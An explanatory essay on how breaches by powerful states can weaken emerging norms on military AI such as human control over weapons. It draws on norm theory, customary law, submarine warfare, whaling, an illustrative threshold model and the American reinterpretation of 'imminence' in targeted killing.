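# How unilateral precedents by leading states erode emerging norms on military AI

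## What counts as a norm, a precedent and erosion

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance footage, suggest targets and steer weapons. Software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve is an AI decision-support system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. No treaty yet regulates military AI as such. States rely on the older laws of war and human rights, and have recently added principles, declarations and summit statements on how they think states should behave. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, counted at least seven international initiatives devoted to governing military AI. They found little agreement among these initiatives beyond the general point that military use of AI should follow existing law and limit harm.

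The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the treaty's 128 parties could not agree in November 2026 on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. They settled for a plan to draft an "instrument". Its legal status remains open, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

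While there are no binding rules on military AI, the conduct of the strongest states matters a good deal. A leading state is one whose military power, technology or standing makes others watch and follow what it does. A unilateral precedent is an act that a state takes without collective approval and that others can later cite or copy. Such precedents may cause norm erosion, a lasting weakening of a norm that shows in states' conduct, in the justifications they give and in how others react. The norms most vulnerable to erosion are emerging norms, which many states voice but which are not yet generally accepted, precise or binding.

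### Norms, habits, principles and laws

A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual academic definition, a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". *What Isn't a Norm?* (Jurkovich, 2019) divides this definition into a sense of "ought", a particular actor and a particular action. A community has to share all three, and they have to be specific enough to identify a violator.

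Habits fail this test because they lack the "ought". Many American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody shames the ones who don't. Moral principles fail it because they don't say whose duty it is to act. A whole society may believe that "nobody should have to live on the streets", yet people regret homelessness without holding anyone responsible for it. "Humans should stay in control of weapons" has much the same problem until somebody says which humans, and what they must do.

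Treaty law is also separate from norms, which can exist without any law. A treaty binds the states that have joined it, even if their officials and citizens never come to share the expectation behind it. Jurkovich gives the example of the United States, which has ratified the UN convention against torture. In a 2016 Reuters poll, 63 percent of American respondents said torture was often or sometimes justified, and only 15 percent said it never was. So a law can exist even where the norm behind it is weak, at least among the public.

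Finnemore and Sikkink identify norms by looking for justifications. The United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, and they argue that it would have had nothing to explain if there were no emerging norm against mines. Jurkovich thinks justification is unreliable evidence, since states also explain and praise generous acts that nobody requires of them, such as pledges of aid to Syria. Jurkovich's stricter test is whether other states disapprove when a state fails to comply. The two positions are closer than they look, because an excuse for falling short is much harder to explain without a norm than a boast about good conduct. Governments freely issue statements about "responsible" military AI, and such statements are weaker evidence of a norm than an excuse or a protest would be.

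### How one act can break a rule and begin another

Customary international law is unwritten law formed by general state practice that states accept as law. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) requires both a general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief of states that their conduct is legally required or permitted. Governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting leaders, but this is mere usage because no one thinks the law demands it. The Commission calls a belief about the law that no practice supports "mere aspiration".

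Practice counts as general when it is widespread, representative and consistent. It need not be old, but some time has to pass, and the Commission rules out "instant custom". The Commission gives particular attention to the states most involved in an activity, such as coastal states in navigation, but warns that this category has nothing to do with "the relative power of States". A leading state's power therefore gives its practice no extra formal weight. It has to influence custom by acting early and visibly, and by producing legal arguments that other states find convenient.

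A state's silence in the face of another state's claim can also count as acceptance, which is called acquiescence. The International Law Commission treats silence as acceptance only if the state knew of the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and was in a situation that called for a response. A government's silence about an operation it never learned of is therefore not acceptance.

Under these rules, a single act can be both a breach and the start of a new rule. The act is unlawful when it happens, but the law changes afterwards if enough states come to treat it as lawful. The International Court of Justice addressed this problem in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States for arming the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan ports. The court said that a customary rule can exist without perfect compliance, as long as states generally follow it and others treat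 departures as breaches. If a state defends an apparent breach by appealing to an exception within the rule, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence fails.

A state may instead claim a right that nobody has recognised before. The International Court of Justice (1986) said that such a claim "might, if shared in principle by other States", tend to modify custom. A breach can therefore change custom only if the state makes a new legal claim and other states accept it. In the Nicaragua case, the United States made no such claim. Its legal argument was collective self-defence, an established exception to the ban on force, and the Court treated its complaints about Nicaragua's ideology and armaments as statements of policy. The Court rejected the self-defence argument, found that the United States had violated the ban, and concluded that no new right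 to intervene on behalf of an opposition had emerged.

The judgment is hard to apply when a state always appeals to self-defence but interprets it a little more broadly each time. The exception then grows while the rule stays formally intact. Whether this confirms the rule depends on how other states respond to each widening.

The conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) allow a state to stay outside a customary rule if it objects clearly and persistently while the rule is still forming. They also say that a resolution cannot by itself create custom, but may be evidence of it or help it develop. A powerful state that dislikes an emerging rule therefore has a strong reason to object and act early.

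### Why young norms have fewer defenders

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a successful norm. During emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade states to adopt a new standard. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for the protection of the wounded. Many norms never get past this stage. If enough states adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which other governments adopt it because their peers have done so and because they want legitimacy and esteem. In the last stage, internalisation, the norm becomes so ordinary that few people discuss it, as with the immunity of medical staff in war.

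The difference in pace can be large. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and about twice as many had accepted the treaty by the end of that year. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the tentative hypothesis, based on few such cases, that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Today that would be about 64 of the UN's 193 members.

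They add that some states are "critical", either because the norm's purpose is compromised without them or because they have unusual moral standing. France and Britain, which both produced landmines, were critical for the first reason, and South Africa under Nelson Mandela for the second. The United States refused to join the landmine treaty and the cascade happened anyway, which is evidence against the claim that a leading state can veto a norm. This evidence applies only partly to autonomous weapons, because agreement among states that neither build nor buy them would leave most of the problem unsolved. Sweijs and Romansky find the views of China, Russia and the United States far apart.

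The model also explains why a state risks less by breaching a norm before the tipping point than after it. Before that point, only the campaigners and the states they have already persuaded will protest. Other governments have taken no position, so they lose nothing by staying quiet, and being told that "proper states don't do this" does not yet shame a state. Often no agreed text defines a violation or sets out how to coordinate a response. The state that acts can argue, sometimes in good faith, that there was no rule to break.

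### Violation and contestation

A violation is conduct that breaks a norm, whether or not the state disputes the norm. Contestation is openly disputing a norm, which a state can do without breaking it. American support for the contras was a violation because the United States used force unlawfully, as the Court found, while agreeing that the ban on force was valid law. The long argument over commercial whaling is contestation. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) traces how objections to the international ban shifted from how to apply it to whether it should exist.

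That shift is between two kinds of dispute. States can dispute a norm's application, meaning whether it covers the case at hand and what it requires there, or its validity, meaning whether anyone should obey it. Suppose that a state's autonomous weapon kills civilians. Its defence ministry would be disputing application if it answered that an officer had set the target area and could have called the weapon back, and validity if it answered that human control is an outdated idea that slows an army down. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a comparison of six cases, links the decline of norms mainly to disputes over validity.

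A violation alone is weak evidence that a norm is eroding. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann note that American breaches of the torture ban might even strengthen it, if the United States presents them as a valid exception or if other states condemn them. But they also hold that constant non-compliance eventually destroys a norm, because states stop trusting that anyone else feels bound by it.

### The emerging norms on military AI

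Four expectations recur in the debate. Human control means that people exercise judgment over a use of force and can intervene in it. Human responsibility means that people answer for what a weapon does. Legal review means that a state checks a new weapon against the law before adopting it. The fourth expectation limits the surveillance of whole populations, which AI makes affordable.

CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. The summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) issued a call to action in 2023, and the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI the same year. Sweijs and Romansky cite critics who complain that neither the call to action nor the declaration defines "responsible". Two of the expectations also have roots in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, on the conduct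 of war, and the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

| Emerging norm | Main text | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over force | 2019 CCW guiding principles, which refer to "human-machine interaction" and a human chain of command | Not binding; states dispute how much control is enough |
| Human responsibility | 2019 CCW guiding principles, under which accountability cannot pass to a machine | Not binding as a text; general law on state responsibility and war crimes still applies |
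| Legal review of weapons | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I; repeated in the 2019 principles and, more loosely, in the US declaration | Binding on parties to the Protocol, which the United States has not ratified |
| Limits on AI-enabled surveillance | Article 17 of the 1966 Covenant, on privacy; 2013 General Assembly resolution on privacy in the digital age | The Covenant binds its parties but predates AI, and states dispute its reach abroad; the resolution is not binding |

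The four meet Jurkovich's test to very different degrees. Legal review specifies both an actor and an act, since the state that acquires a weapon must determine whether using it would be lawful. A state that conducts no review has plainly failed to comply. Human control is the most widely discussed of the four and the least specific, so one government can call a system compliant while another calls the same system a violation. This vagueness gives leading states an opportunity to shape the norm, because the practice of the first users may define the required conduct where a text does not.

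### Three questions to ask after a breach

Researchers disagree about how to measure a norm's strength. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) attributes competing conclusions partly to the choice of dimension: some scholars look at legal form and institutions, others at compliance, others at how far states agree in what they profess. A usable yardstick has to combine conduct with talk. After any breach by a leading state, three questions do most of the work:

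1. Do other states do it more?
2. Do they defend it as legitimate?
3. Do objections weaken?

The question about conduct concerns other states because repetition by the same government shows only that its policy has not changed. The question about legitimacy separates states that defend a practice openly from those that deny or conceal it, and so concede that they have something to hide. The question about objections needs some care because protest may fade when governments accept a practice, but also when they are tired, afraid, or allied to the state concerned.

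Conduct alone is a misleading measure of a norm's strength. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that a norm is holding as long as most states comply and states still describe non-compliance as non-compliance, so more breaches do not prove erosion. Few breaches may reflect inability rather than restraint, because most states have never had an advanced autonomous weapon to misuse. The conduct that matters with military AI is also often invisible. A drone under close supervision and one that picks its own targets can look identical from the ground, and armed forces seldom publish how long an officer spent reviewing a software recommendation.

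What states say is not enough evidence on its own either. Sweijs and Romansky describe "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm for the sake of its reputation without changing its behaviour. The answers are strong evidence only when taken together. If use spreads while users still deny it and other states still protest, the norm is often violated but still holds. If use spreads, its users defend it openly and the protests subside, the norm is eroding. Even then, the leading state's act may not be the cause, since a weapon that becomes cheap and effective will spread without anyone's example. The case for precedent is strongest where later users cite the earlier act or borrow the legal argument made for it.

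## Under what conditions a breach weakens a norm

Scholars disagree about when a breach does lasting damage. In *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, an Oxford handbook chapter, Lesch and Zimmermann sort the competing explanations for why norms gain or lose strength into five groups. Precedent and deviance form one group, and the others are power and coercion, socialisation and stigma, contestation and crisis, and the building of institutions and law. Lesch and Zimmermann call for research that combines these causes and identifies the conditions under which a norm begins to strengthen or weaken.

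The rules on submarine warfare are a good test of the rival theories because navies broke them on a huge scale in both world wars, and the aftermath was different each time.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the older law of naval war, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship had to stop and search it, and could sink it only as a last resort, once the people on board were safe. Submarines were badly suited to this because they lost their main protection when they surfaced to give a warning, and they had no room for the people they were supposed to rescue. Unrestricted submarine warfare means sinking merchant ships without warning and without seeing to the safety of their crews.

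Germany fully adopted unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917. 1914-1918-Online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* describes a government that had more than 100 submarines and was desperate after a failed potato crop, with no end to the war in sight. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace. The Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* puts shipping losses over the whole war at more than twelve million tons.

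The rule survived this. Britain tried to have submarines banned, and a treaty signed in Washington in 1922 repeated that they had to follow the same law as surface ships. That treaty never entered into force, but Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which *The Ethics of War and the Law of the Sea* says is sometimes called the "cruiser rule", restated the requirement, and a 1936 protocol that Germany joined reaffirmed it. A 1932 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute acknowledged that the war had upset many traditions but denied that this changed the law, which it said "rejects the purely arbitrary as precedent".

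In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all sank merchant ships on sight. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had violated the 1936 protocol. But it did not count these violations toward his sentence, because the British Admiralty had ordered similar attacks in the Skagerrak and the American Admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that the United States did the same in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The rule is still in force, and the American naval manual still holds submarines to the same standard as surface ships. But the law has developed little since the war. CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* quotes a description of the duty to rescue survivors as "one of the least developed areas of the law of armed conflict".

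### Strong challengers and precise rules

Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, count the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare among those that have disappeared or are disappearing. In their account, a norm begins to erode when states break it and nobody punishes them, and the erosion is complete when states no longer describe the new practice as non-compliance.

Many unpunished breaches do no such damage, so the theory needs further conditions. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, draw these from six case studies. The most important is whether the states challenging the norm are stronger than those defending it. If they are, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its environment is. A precise norm in a changing environment dies because states cannot reinterpret its wording to fit the new situation, while a vague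 norm in a stable environment survives, but states reinterpret it to cover less.

The theory explains the difference between 1918 and 1945 rather well. After the First World War, the main challenger had lost and the strongest naval powers wanted the rule restored. By the end of the Second, the victors had broken it themselves, so no powerful state had an interest in enforcing it. The rule was also precise enough that a navy torpedoing ships on sight could hardly claim to be interpreting it loosely. The 1930 text, for example, specified that lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless land or another ship was close enough to save the people in them.

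The claim that the submarine norm died fits states' conduct better than it fits the law. A norm is not dead in the ordinary sense if a tribunal still applies it and a leading navy still prints it in its manual. *International Norm Disputes* found that the relative power of the challengers mattered in its two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. In its four contemporary cases, norms weakened when states came to see the procedures of international institutions as unfair. Six cases are too few to settle whether power matters less today, but they are a reason not to predict the future of military AI from the submarine record alone.

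Panke and Petersohn also find that states frequently negotiate to change a norm when it belongs to an international organisation or regime, but stop complying when it does not. The emerging norms on military AI fall between these cases, because states can discuss them in the CCW but do not yet have a binding rule to renegotiate.

Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, a short essay written during the first Trump administration, argue that norms can erode gradually or collapse quickly. Small infractions can wear a norm down at its edges if its defenders respond weakly, as with Russia's annexation of Crimea, which took part of Ukraine rather than all of it. A norm can collapse quickly when powerful states stop regarding a practice as legitimate, as when Britain turned against the slave trade. Most people now welcome several of the rapid collapses the essay describes, but powerful states can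 undo beneficial norms in the same way.

### What states say about the breach

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes after a breach tend to weaken a norm if they are about whether the norm is valid, but usually strengthen it if they are about how it applies, because these disputes clarify what it covers.

Their example of a useful dispute concerns the "responsibility to protect". UN members agreed in 2005 that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states should step in, through the UN, if it fails. In 2008 a tropical storm devastated Myanmar and the military government rejected foreign help. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to invoke the new norm. Other governments refused, and the exchange made clear that the norm does not cover natural disasters unless the government is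 itself responsible for massive harm. Governments also held that Russia misapplied the norm when it invoked it in Georgia. The UN General Assembly could have reopened the agreement in 2009, but the vast majority of members declined.

The responsibility to protect is an especially relevant case because many scholars still regarded it as an emerging norm at the time. Critics pointed out that states invoked it selectively and ignored it in real crises. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann answer that an abstract norm always leaves room for argument about particular cases, especially when it requires states to act rather than refrain from acting. Human control over weapons is abstract and requires people to act, so their theory would predict constant argument about which systems satisfy it. Such argument becomes worrying if it never settles anything, because states then lose track of what the norm requires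 of them.

By contrast, opponents of the ban on commercial whaling moved from disputing its exemptions to attacking the ban itself. The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium in 1982, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. At first Japan, for instance, took great trouble to defend its hunting as permitted scientific research. During the 1990s the whaling states and their allies began to criticize the ban as a Western imposition on other people's diets and on the sustainable use of natural resources. In 2006 they passed a declaration against it in the commission, though they lacked the three-quarters majority needed to lift it.

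Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give two reasons for the shift. First, campaigners and the United States pressed so hard, with sanctions and direct action against whaling ships, that whaling became a matter of national principle in countries where it had almost no economic value. Second, no body could rule on disputed cases, so every disagreement about an exemption added to the larger dispute. The CCW also has no court or committee to rule on whether a particular weapon leaves enough control to a human.

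Whaling is also a problem for the idea that norms erode through a spiral of unpunished breaches. Support for the ban had weakened considerably by 2012, yet Norway and Iceland together took only 516 minke whales commercially that year. Japan waited until 2019 to leave the commission and resume commercial whaling. The opposite happened with the submarine rule. Compliance collapsed during the war, though hardly any government said the rule was wrong. A norm can therefore lose its legitimacy long before states stop following it, or the reverse.

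The distinction between application and validity has a weakness that matters a lot for leading states. Lesch and Marxsen (2023) object in *Norm Contestation in the Law Against War* that it treats the core of a norm as fixed, although states sometimes present radically new claims as interpretations of existing law. Their example is pre-emptive self-defence against remote threats. Its supporters describe it as ordinary self-defence under the UN Charter, so the exception grows while the ban on force looks unchanged.

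Lesch and Marxsen therefore add the category of legislative contestation, in which a state disputes the general scope of a rule, sometimes with the aim of changing it. A state can instead ask for an exception. Many of the NATO members that bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 called the operation a special case, and the German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, warned that the decision must not become a precedent. A state can limit the damage to a rule this way, but if it announces a general right, it invites others to claim the same right.

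*Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer, 2025) makes a related distinction between the justification a state gives and the conduct it claims is acceptable. In this account, a dispute can end with agreement on both, on one, or on neither. Governments may tolerate an operation while rejecting the legal argument for it, or accept the argument but deny that it covers the operation. If they accept only the operation, a later state can cite the operation but not an agreed reason for it. The precedent is then weaker, though still useful to a government that wants to defend similar conduct.

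A state may also weaken a norm more by openly claiming the right to breach it than by denying the breach. Charli Carpenter raised this possibility on the blog Duck of Minerva while discussing an article by Ryder McKeown on American interrogation policy. If McKeown is right, Carpenter suggested, activists who force a government to state its policy on killing terror suspects may be defeating their own purpose, because the government might openly claim the right to kill them. Carpenter was not convinced by the evidence, and noted that a violation might damage the violator's moral authority as much as the norm. If it does, a leading state's breach would carry less weight as a precedent.

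### Whether norms die at all, and whether emerging ones can

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think that much of this literature starts from a mistake. They re-examine four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the requirement to declare war formally. They find that none of the four died, in the sense of ceasing "to exist in any form". Instead, they find norms becoming obsolete, being replaced by other norms, or changing in content.

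Their explanation is that norms belong to larger structures. The rule about merchant crews, for example, is part of a wider body of law that protects people who are not fighting. A breach of one rule leaves the others in force, and they provide reasons to restore it. They also recommend taking a long view, since a norm that seems to be declining may come back in modified form. An observer in 1917 could reasonably have concluded that the submarine rule was finished, but the treaty of 1930 reaffirmed it.

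Despite repeated breaches, most states comply with the ban on the use of force most of the time, and violators usually still appeal to the law. Lesch and Marxsen recall that the lawyer Thomas Franck asked in 1970 who had killed the ban, and argued that superpower interventions had eroded it "beyond recognition". Other scholars have since reached the same conclusion after one war or another.

Percy and Sandholtz's finding that norms rarely die may not extend to emerging norms. The four norms they examine were all established enough for somebody to declare them dead. A proposed norm that fails before most states accept it never gets into such a sample, so emerging norms could fail often without contradicting the finding.

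The protective mechanism is also weaker for a young norm, though not absent. Human control over weapons is related to older norms, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and the responsibility of commanders for what their forces do. Those norms are well established, and a leading state that fields an autonomous weapon is unlikely to destroy them. But they do not require a person to approve each target. That requirement could disappear while the older norms survive, and a government could truthfully say that it still respects the law of war.

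Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a norm's survival. For emerging norms, how the norm changes matters more than whether it survives. Suppose states at first expect an officer to approve every strike, but after ten years of practice expect only that an officer has marked the area on a map where strikes are allowed. Percy and Sandholtz would call this modification, and they would be right that a norm of human control still exists, but people inside that area would have lost most of the protection the norm was meant to give them.

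### What each theory predicts for an autonomous weapon

A leading state might use a weapon that selects and attacks people without anyone approving the individual targets, and say openly that the officer who launched it was in control. The theories differ on what would happen next, and different observations would count against each of them.

| Theory | Expected result | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
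| Panke and Petersohn | If the user and its supporters are stronger than the objectors, "control" comes to mean less | The objectors are weaker, but their stricter meaning prevails |
| Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | The norm holds, and may become clearer, while states argue only about whether this weapon met it | Everyone professes the norm, but it stops restricting anything |
| Percy and Sandholtz | Some norm of human control survives, perhaps in a different form | States stop expecting any human role at all |
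| Fazal and Gunitsky | Slow erosion if the response is weak, or fast collapse if leading states reject the norm | Repeated weak responses leave the norm as strong as before |

Panke and Petersohn's theory makes its clearest predictions about precise norms in changing surroundings and vague norms in stable ones. Human control is a vague norm in fast-changing surroundings, so the theory is least certain here. The norm is also loose enough that a government can nearly always find a reading that permits what it wants to do, and hardly ever needs to attack the norm's validity. Human control could therefore realistically weaken without such attacks, which would count against Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory.

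### A threshold model of how breaches spread

None of these theories explains exactly how one state's breach leads to another's, but a simple model can make the mechanism explicit. The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed the basic idea in 1978 to explain riots. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually everyone riots. Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 leaves the crowd almost identical, but then only one person riots.

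The example below uses invented numbers and does not estimate how real states behave. It has eight states. The leading state has weight 3, because others pay more attention to it, and the other seven have weight 1 each, for a total of 10. Each of the seven breaches the norm once the weighted share of states in breach reaches its threshold. The thresholds are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

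If the leading state breaches, the share rises from 0 to 3/10, or 0.3. The state with threshold 0.3 then breaches too, which raises the share to 0.4. The state with threshold 0.4 follows, raising the share to 0.5, and so on until all eight are in breach.

| Starting point | Share after the first breach | What happens next | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading state breaches | 0.3 | All seven others follow, one after another | 1.0 |
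| One small state breaches | 0.1 | Nobody follows, since every threshold is at least 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The leading state breaches, but the 0.4 threshold is now 0.6 | 0.3 | One state follows, and the next needs a share of 0.5 | 0.4 |

Raising that one threshold keeps six states from following the breach, including five whose attitudes have not changed. The average threshold of the seven rises only from 0.60 to about 0.63. A survey of government opinion would barely detect that difference, so average support for a norm is a poor guide to whether a breach will spread. It matters more whether the sequence of thresholds has a gap just above the point that the leading state can reach alone.

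This is a reason to concentrate diplomatic effort on the states most likely to breach the norm second or third. Protest and the prospect of sanctions could raise their thresholds. A vague norm probably lowers them, because a government that can describe its conduct as compliant risks less by acting early.

The leader's effect depends on which states are left to follow it, as well as on its weight. In this model, the leader's breach can spread because the states with the lowest thresholds have not yet breached. Three small states that breach together also produce a share of 0.3, but if they are the three with the lowest thresholds, the next state needs 0.6 and nobody follows. The result also depends on the weight assigned to the leader. With a weight of 2, its breach would produce a share of 2/9, about 0.22, and the norm would hold.

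The model's thresholds are fixed, but a shocking breach might make other governments more determined to comply. It also assumes that no state ever returns to compliance, although navies returned to the submarine rule after 1918. Because the model counts only conduct, universal breach in it does not mean that the norm has died, so the result is compatible with Percy and Sandholtz's argument.

### The common-cause problem

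A more serious difficulty is that the same sequence can occur when no state influences any other. Max Weber gave the example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Someone opens an umbrella first and others follow within seconds, but everyone is responding to the rain.

Falling prices could produce the same pattern even if the eight states paid no attention to each other. In this version, each state buys an autonomous weapon as soon as it can afford one. The leading state is the richest and buys at a price of 100. The price then falls by 10 a year, and the others buy one at a time, in the same order as before. The weighted share of users again rises from 0.3 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. An observer with a complete record of who used the weapon and when could not tell whether precedent or price had led the other states to adopt it.

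The right policy depends on whether precedent or price drives the spread. If precedent does, persuading the leading state to hold back would stop the spread. If price does, the leading state's restraint would remove only one of the eight users, and export controls or limits on components might do more good than a declaration by that state.

Submarine warfare shows how hard it is to tell whether one state's breach led to another's. Germany adopted unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 and the United States did so in 1941, so the German precedent may have had a delayed effect. But *Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, a study from the US Naval War College, cites the historian Talbott, who argues that the American navy had decided on the policy some time before Pearl Harbor and that technology drove it. Any navy with submarines had difficulty warning and rescuing merchant crews. If Talbott is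 right, the United States might have made the same decision without a German example.

Falling prices and precedent will often both contribute to a weapon's use. Price determines which governments can use the weapon, and precedent may affect how soon they use it, against whom, and whether they admit it. To separate the two, a researcher can look for states that had the technology for years but started using it only after a leading state did. States that could afford the weapon but abstained are also informative, because they show that price was not the only factor.

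A legal argument borrowed from the earlier user is a further sign of influence, though an uncertain one, because a government that had already made up its mind would still choose the most respectable justification available. The evidence is stronger when the government had previously rejected the argument, or when officials who opposed the weapon gave way after a leading state had used the argument successfully.

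## Reinterpreting existing law: targeted killing

The United States criticised Israel for targeted killing, then adopted the same legal argument for its own use. Targeted killing is a state's planned killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody. *Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn, 2018) reports that Israel was the only state with a regular programme of such killings before September 2001. In July 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed "distress and opposition", and the ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, called them "extrajudicial killings". In November 2002, the CIA killed an al-Qaeda suspect in Yemen with a drone. American officials admitted in private that they relied on the same legal rationale as Israel.

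A state can justify an act that the law seems to forbid, without challenging the law itself, by broadening the meaning of a word in an existing exception until it covers the act. States justified targeted killing as self-defence in this way, by broadening the meaning of "imminent". If other governments adopt the broader meaning or don't object to it, any state can use it, including the first state's rivals.

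### The American ban on assassination

After a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, President Gerald Ford banned assassination by executive order in 1976. The order did not define assassination. The word usually means killing a prominent person for political reasons, and lawyers still dispute whether it covers killing terrorism suspects.

Banka and Quinn show that the ban restrained American governments for 25 years despite this gap. In 1984, Oliver North, an official at the National Security Council, proposed hiring Lebanese teams to kill people who had bombed American facilities. The CIA's general counsel thought self-defence would make this lawful, but the agency's deputy director thought it would violate the ban. Ronald Reagan approved the plan, then dropped it after a prospective contractor set off an unauthorised car bomb that killed 80 people.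 In 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies, Bill Clinton authorised the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. CIA officials later testified that they had thought they could kill him only during a credible attempt to capture him. One senior officer said he would have refused a direct order to kill bin Laden.

After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush authorised the CIA to kill al-Qaeda members anywhere, but left the ban on assassination in place. An anonymous official later described the self-defence exemption as "a legal fabrication to save face". Robert Grenier, who had led the CIA's counterterrorism work, said that activities the agency would have called assassination before the attacks had become an exercise of the right of self-defence.

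This change was strikingly fast, given how firmly CIA officers had resisted earlier proposals. Kutz (2014) offers an explanation in *How Norms Die: Torture and Assassination in American Security Policy*. Norms that limit force take hold best among professionals who are fairly insulated from politics and expect to act consistently over many years, but in a democracy, public panic and politicians' appeals to the public interest can override those professionals. Technology also contributed. In 1999 a CIA drone spotted bin Laden, but the Pentagon needed five hours to prepare a missile strike and he got away. Armed drones removed the delay and put no American lives at risk.

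The Yemen strike, in November 2002, killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi and five other people. Asma Jahangir, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that it could set an "alarming precedent". The United States refused to discuss the strike itself, but replied that it was at war with al-Qaeda, which had a presence in more than 60 countries, and could attack any member who had not surrendered or been disabled. In an armed conflict a state may attack enemy fighters without waiting for an imminent threat, so under this argument the United States did not have to show that one existed. But the argument depended on the idea of a war without borders, which many lawyers rejected, so American officials needed one that would work outside a recognised war.

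### How "imminent" lost its deadline

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally, so that a state must wait until an attack occurs. Others accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline* test, which dates from the 1840s and is named after an American steamer that British forces had destroyed. The test requires a threat that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The International Court of Justice has never ruled on whether a state may act against an imminent attack.

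Schmidt and Trenta (2018), in *Changes in the Law of Self-Defence*, distinguish four types of self-defence claim by when the state uses force. Reactive self-defence follows an attack, and interceptive self-defence stops one that is under way. Pre-emptive self-defence responds to a palpable and immediate threat. Preventive self-defence stops a conjectural threat from becoming immediate.

The Bush administration's 2002 security strategy blurred the distinction between imminent and more distant threats and claimed a right to act against threats before they were "fully formed". Most governments and international bodies rejected this claim, but in doing so many of them endorsed force against imminent threats. That position looked moderate beside the administration's, although the prevailing view before 2001 had been stricter.

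Barack Obama's lawyers changed the meaning of "imminence" while keeping the term. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued internally for an "elongated" notion of it. In 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said at Harvard that other countries increasingly recognised a "more flexible understanding" of imminence. In 2012 the attorney general, Eric Holder, listed three considerations for judging it: the window of opportunity to act, the harm that missing it would cause, and the likelihood of preventing future attacks. The Justice Department had gone further in a paper that reached the press in 2013, arguing that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence that a specific attack would happen soon.

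Suppose that intelligence officers locate a man who has organised bombings and is probably planning another, but they do not know the date or the target. Under the *Caroline* test, the state cannot yet use force in self-defence. Under the Justice Department's reading, it may kill him now because it may never find him again. This reading makes imminence depend largely on the attacking state's opportunities to strike rather than on when the enemy will attack, and it treats a person who continually plots attacks as an imminent threat at all times.

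American officials later partly reversed this change. In 2016 Brian Egan, Koh's successor, restored the "immediacy" of the threat to the list of factors for judging imminence, alongside the probability and likely scale of an attack. His criteria closely followed an article by Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office. Egan also said that the United States applied imminence as a matter of policy even where the law did not require it, so the government could still rely on its older argument that it was at war.

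### "Unwilling or unable"

A government that wants to kill someone abroad has to justify striking on another state's territory, as well as show that the threat is imminent. Yemen and Pakistan secretly consented to many of the American strikes. Where a government refuses consent, the attacking state can argue that that government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat itself, and that force against an armed group on its territory is therefore lawful without its consent. The United States made this argument in 2014 for its strikes on Islamic State in Syria.

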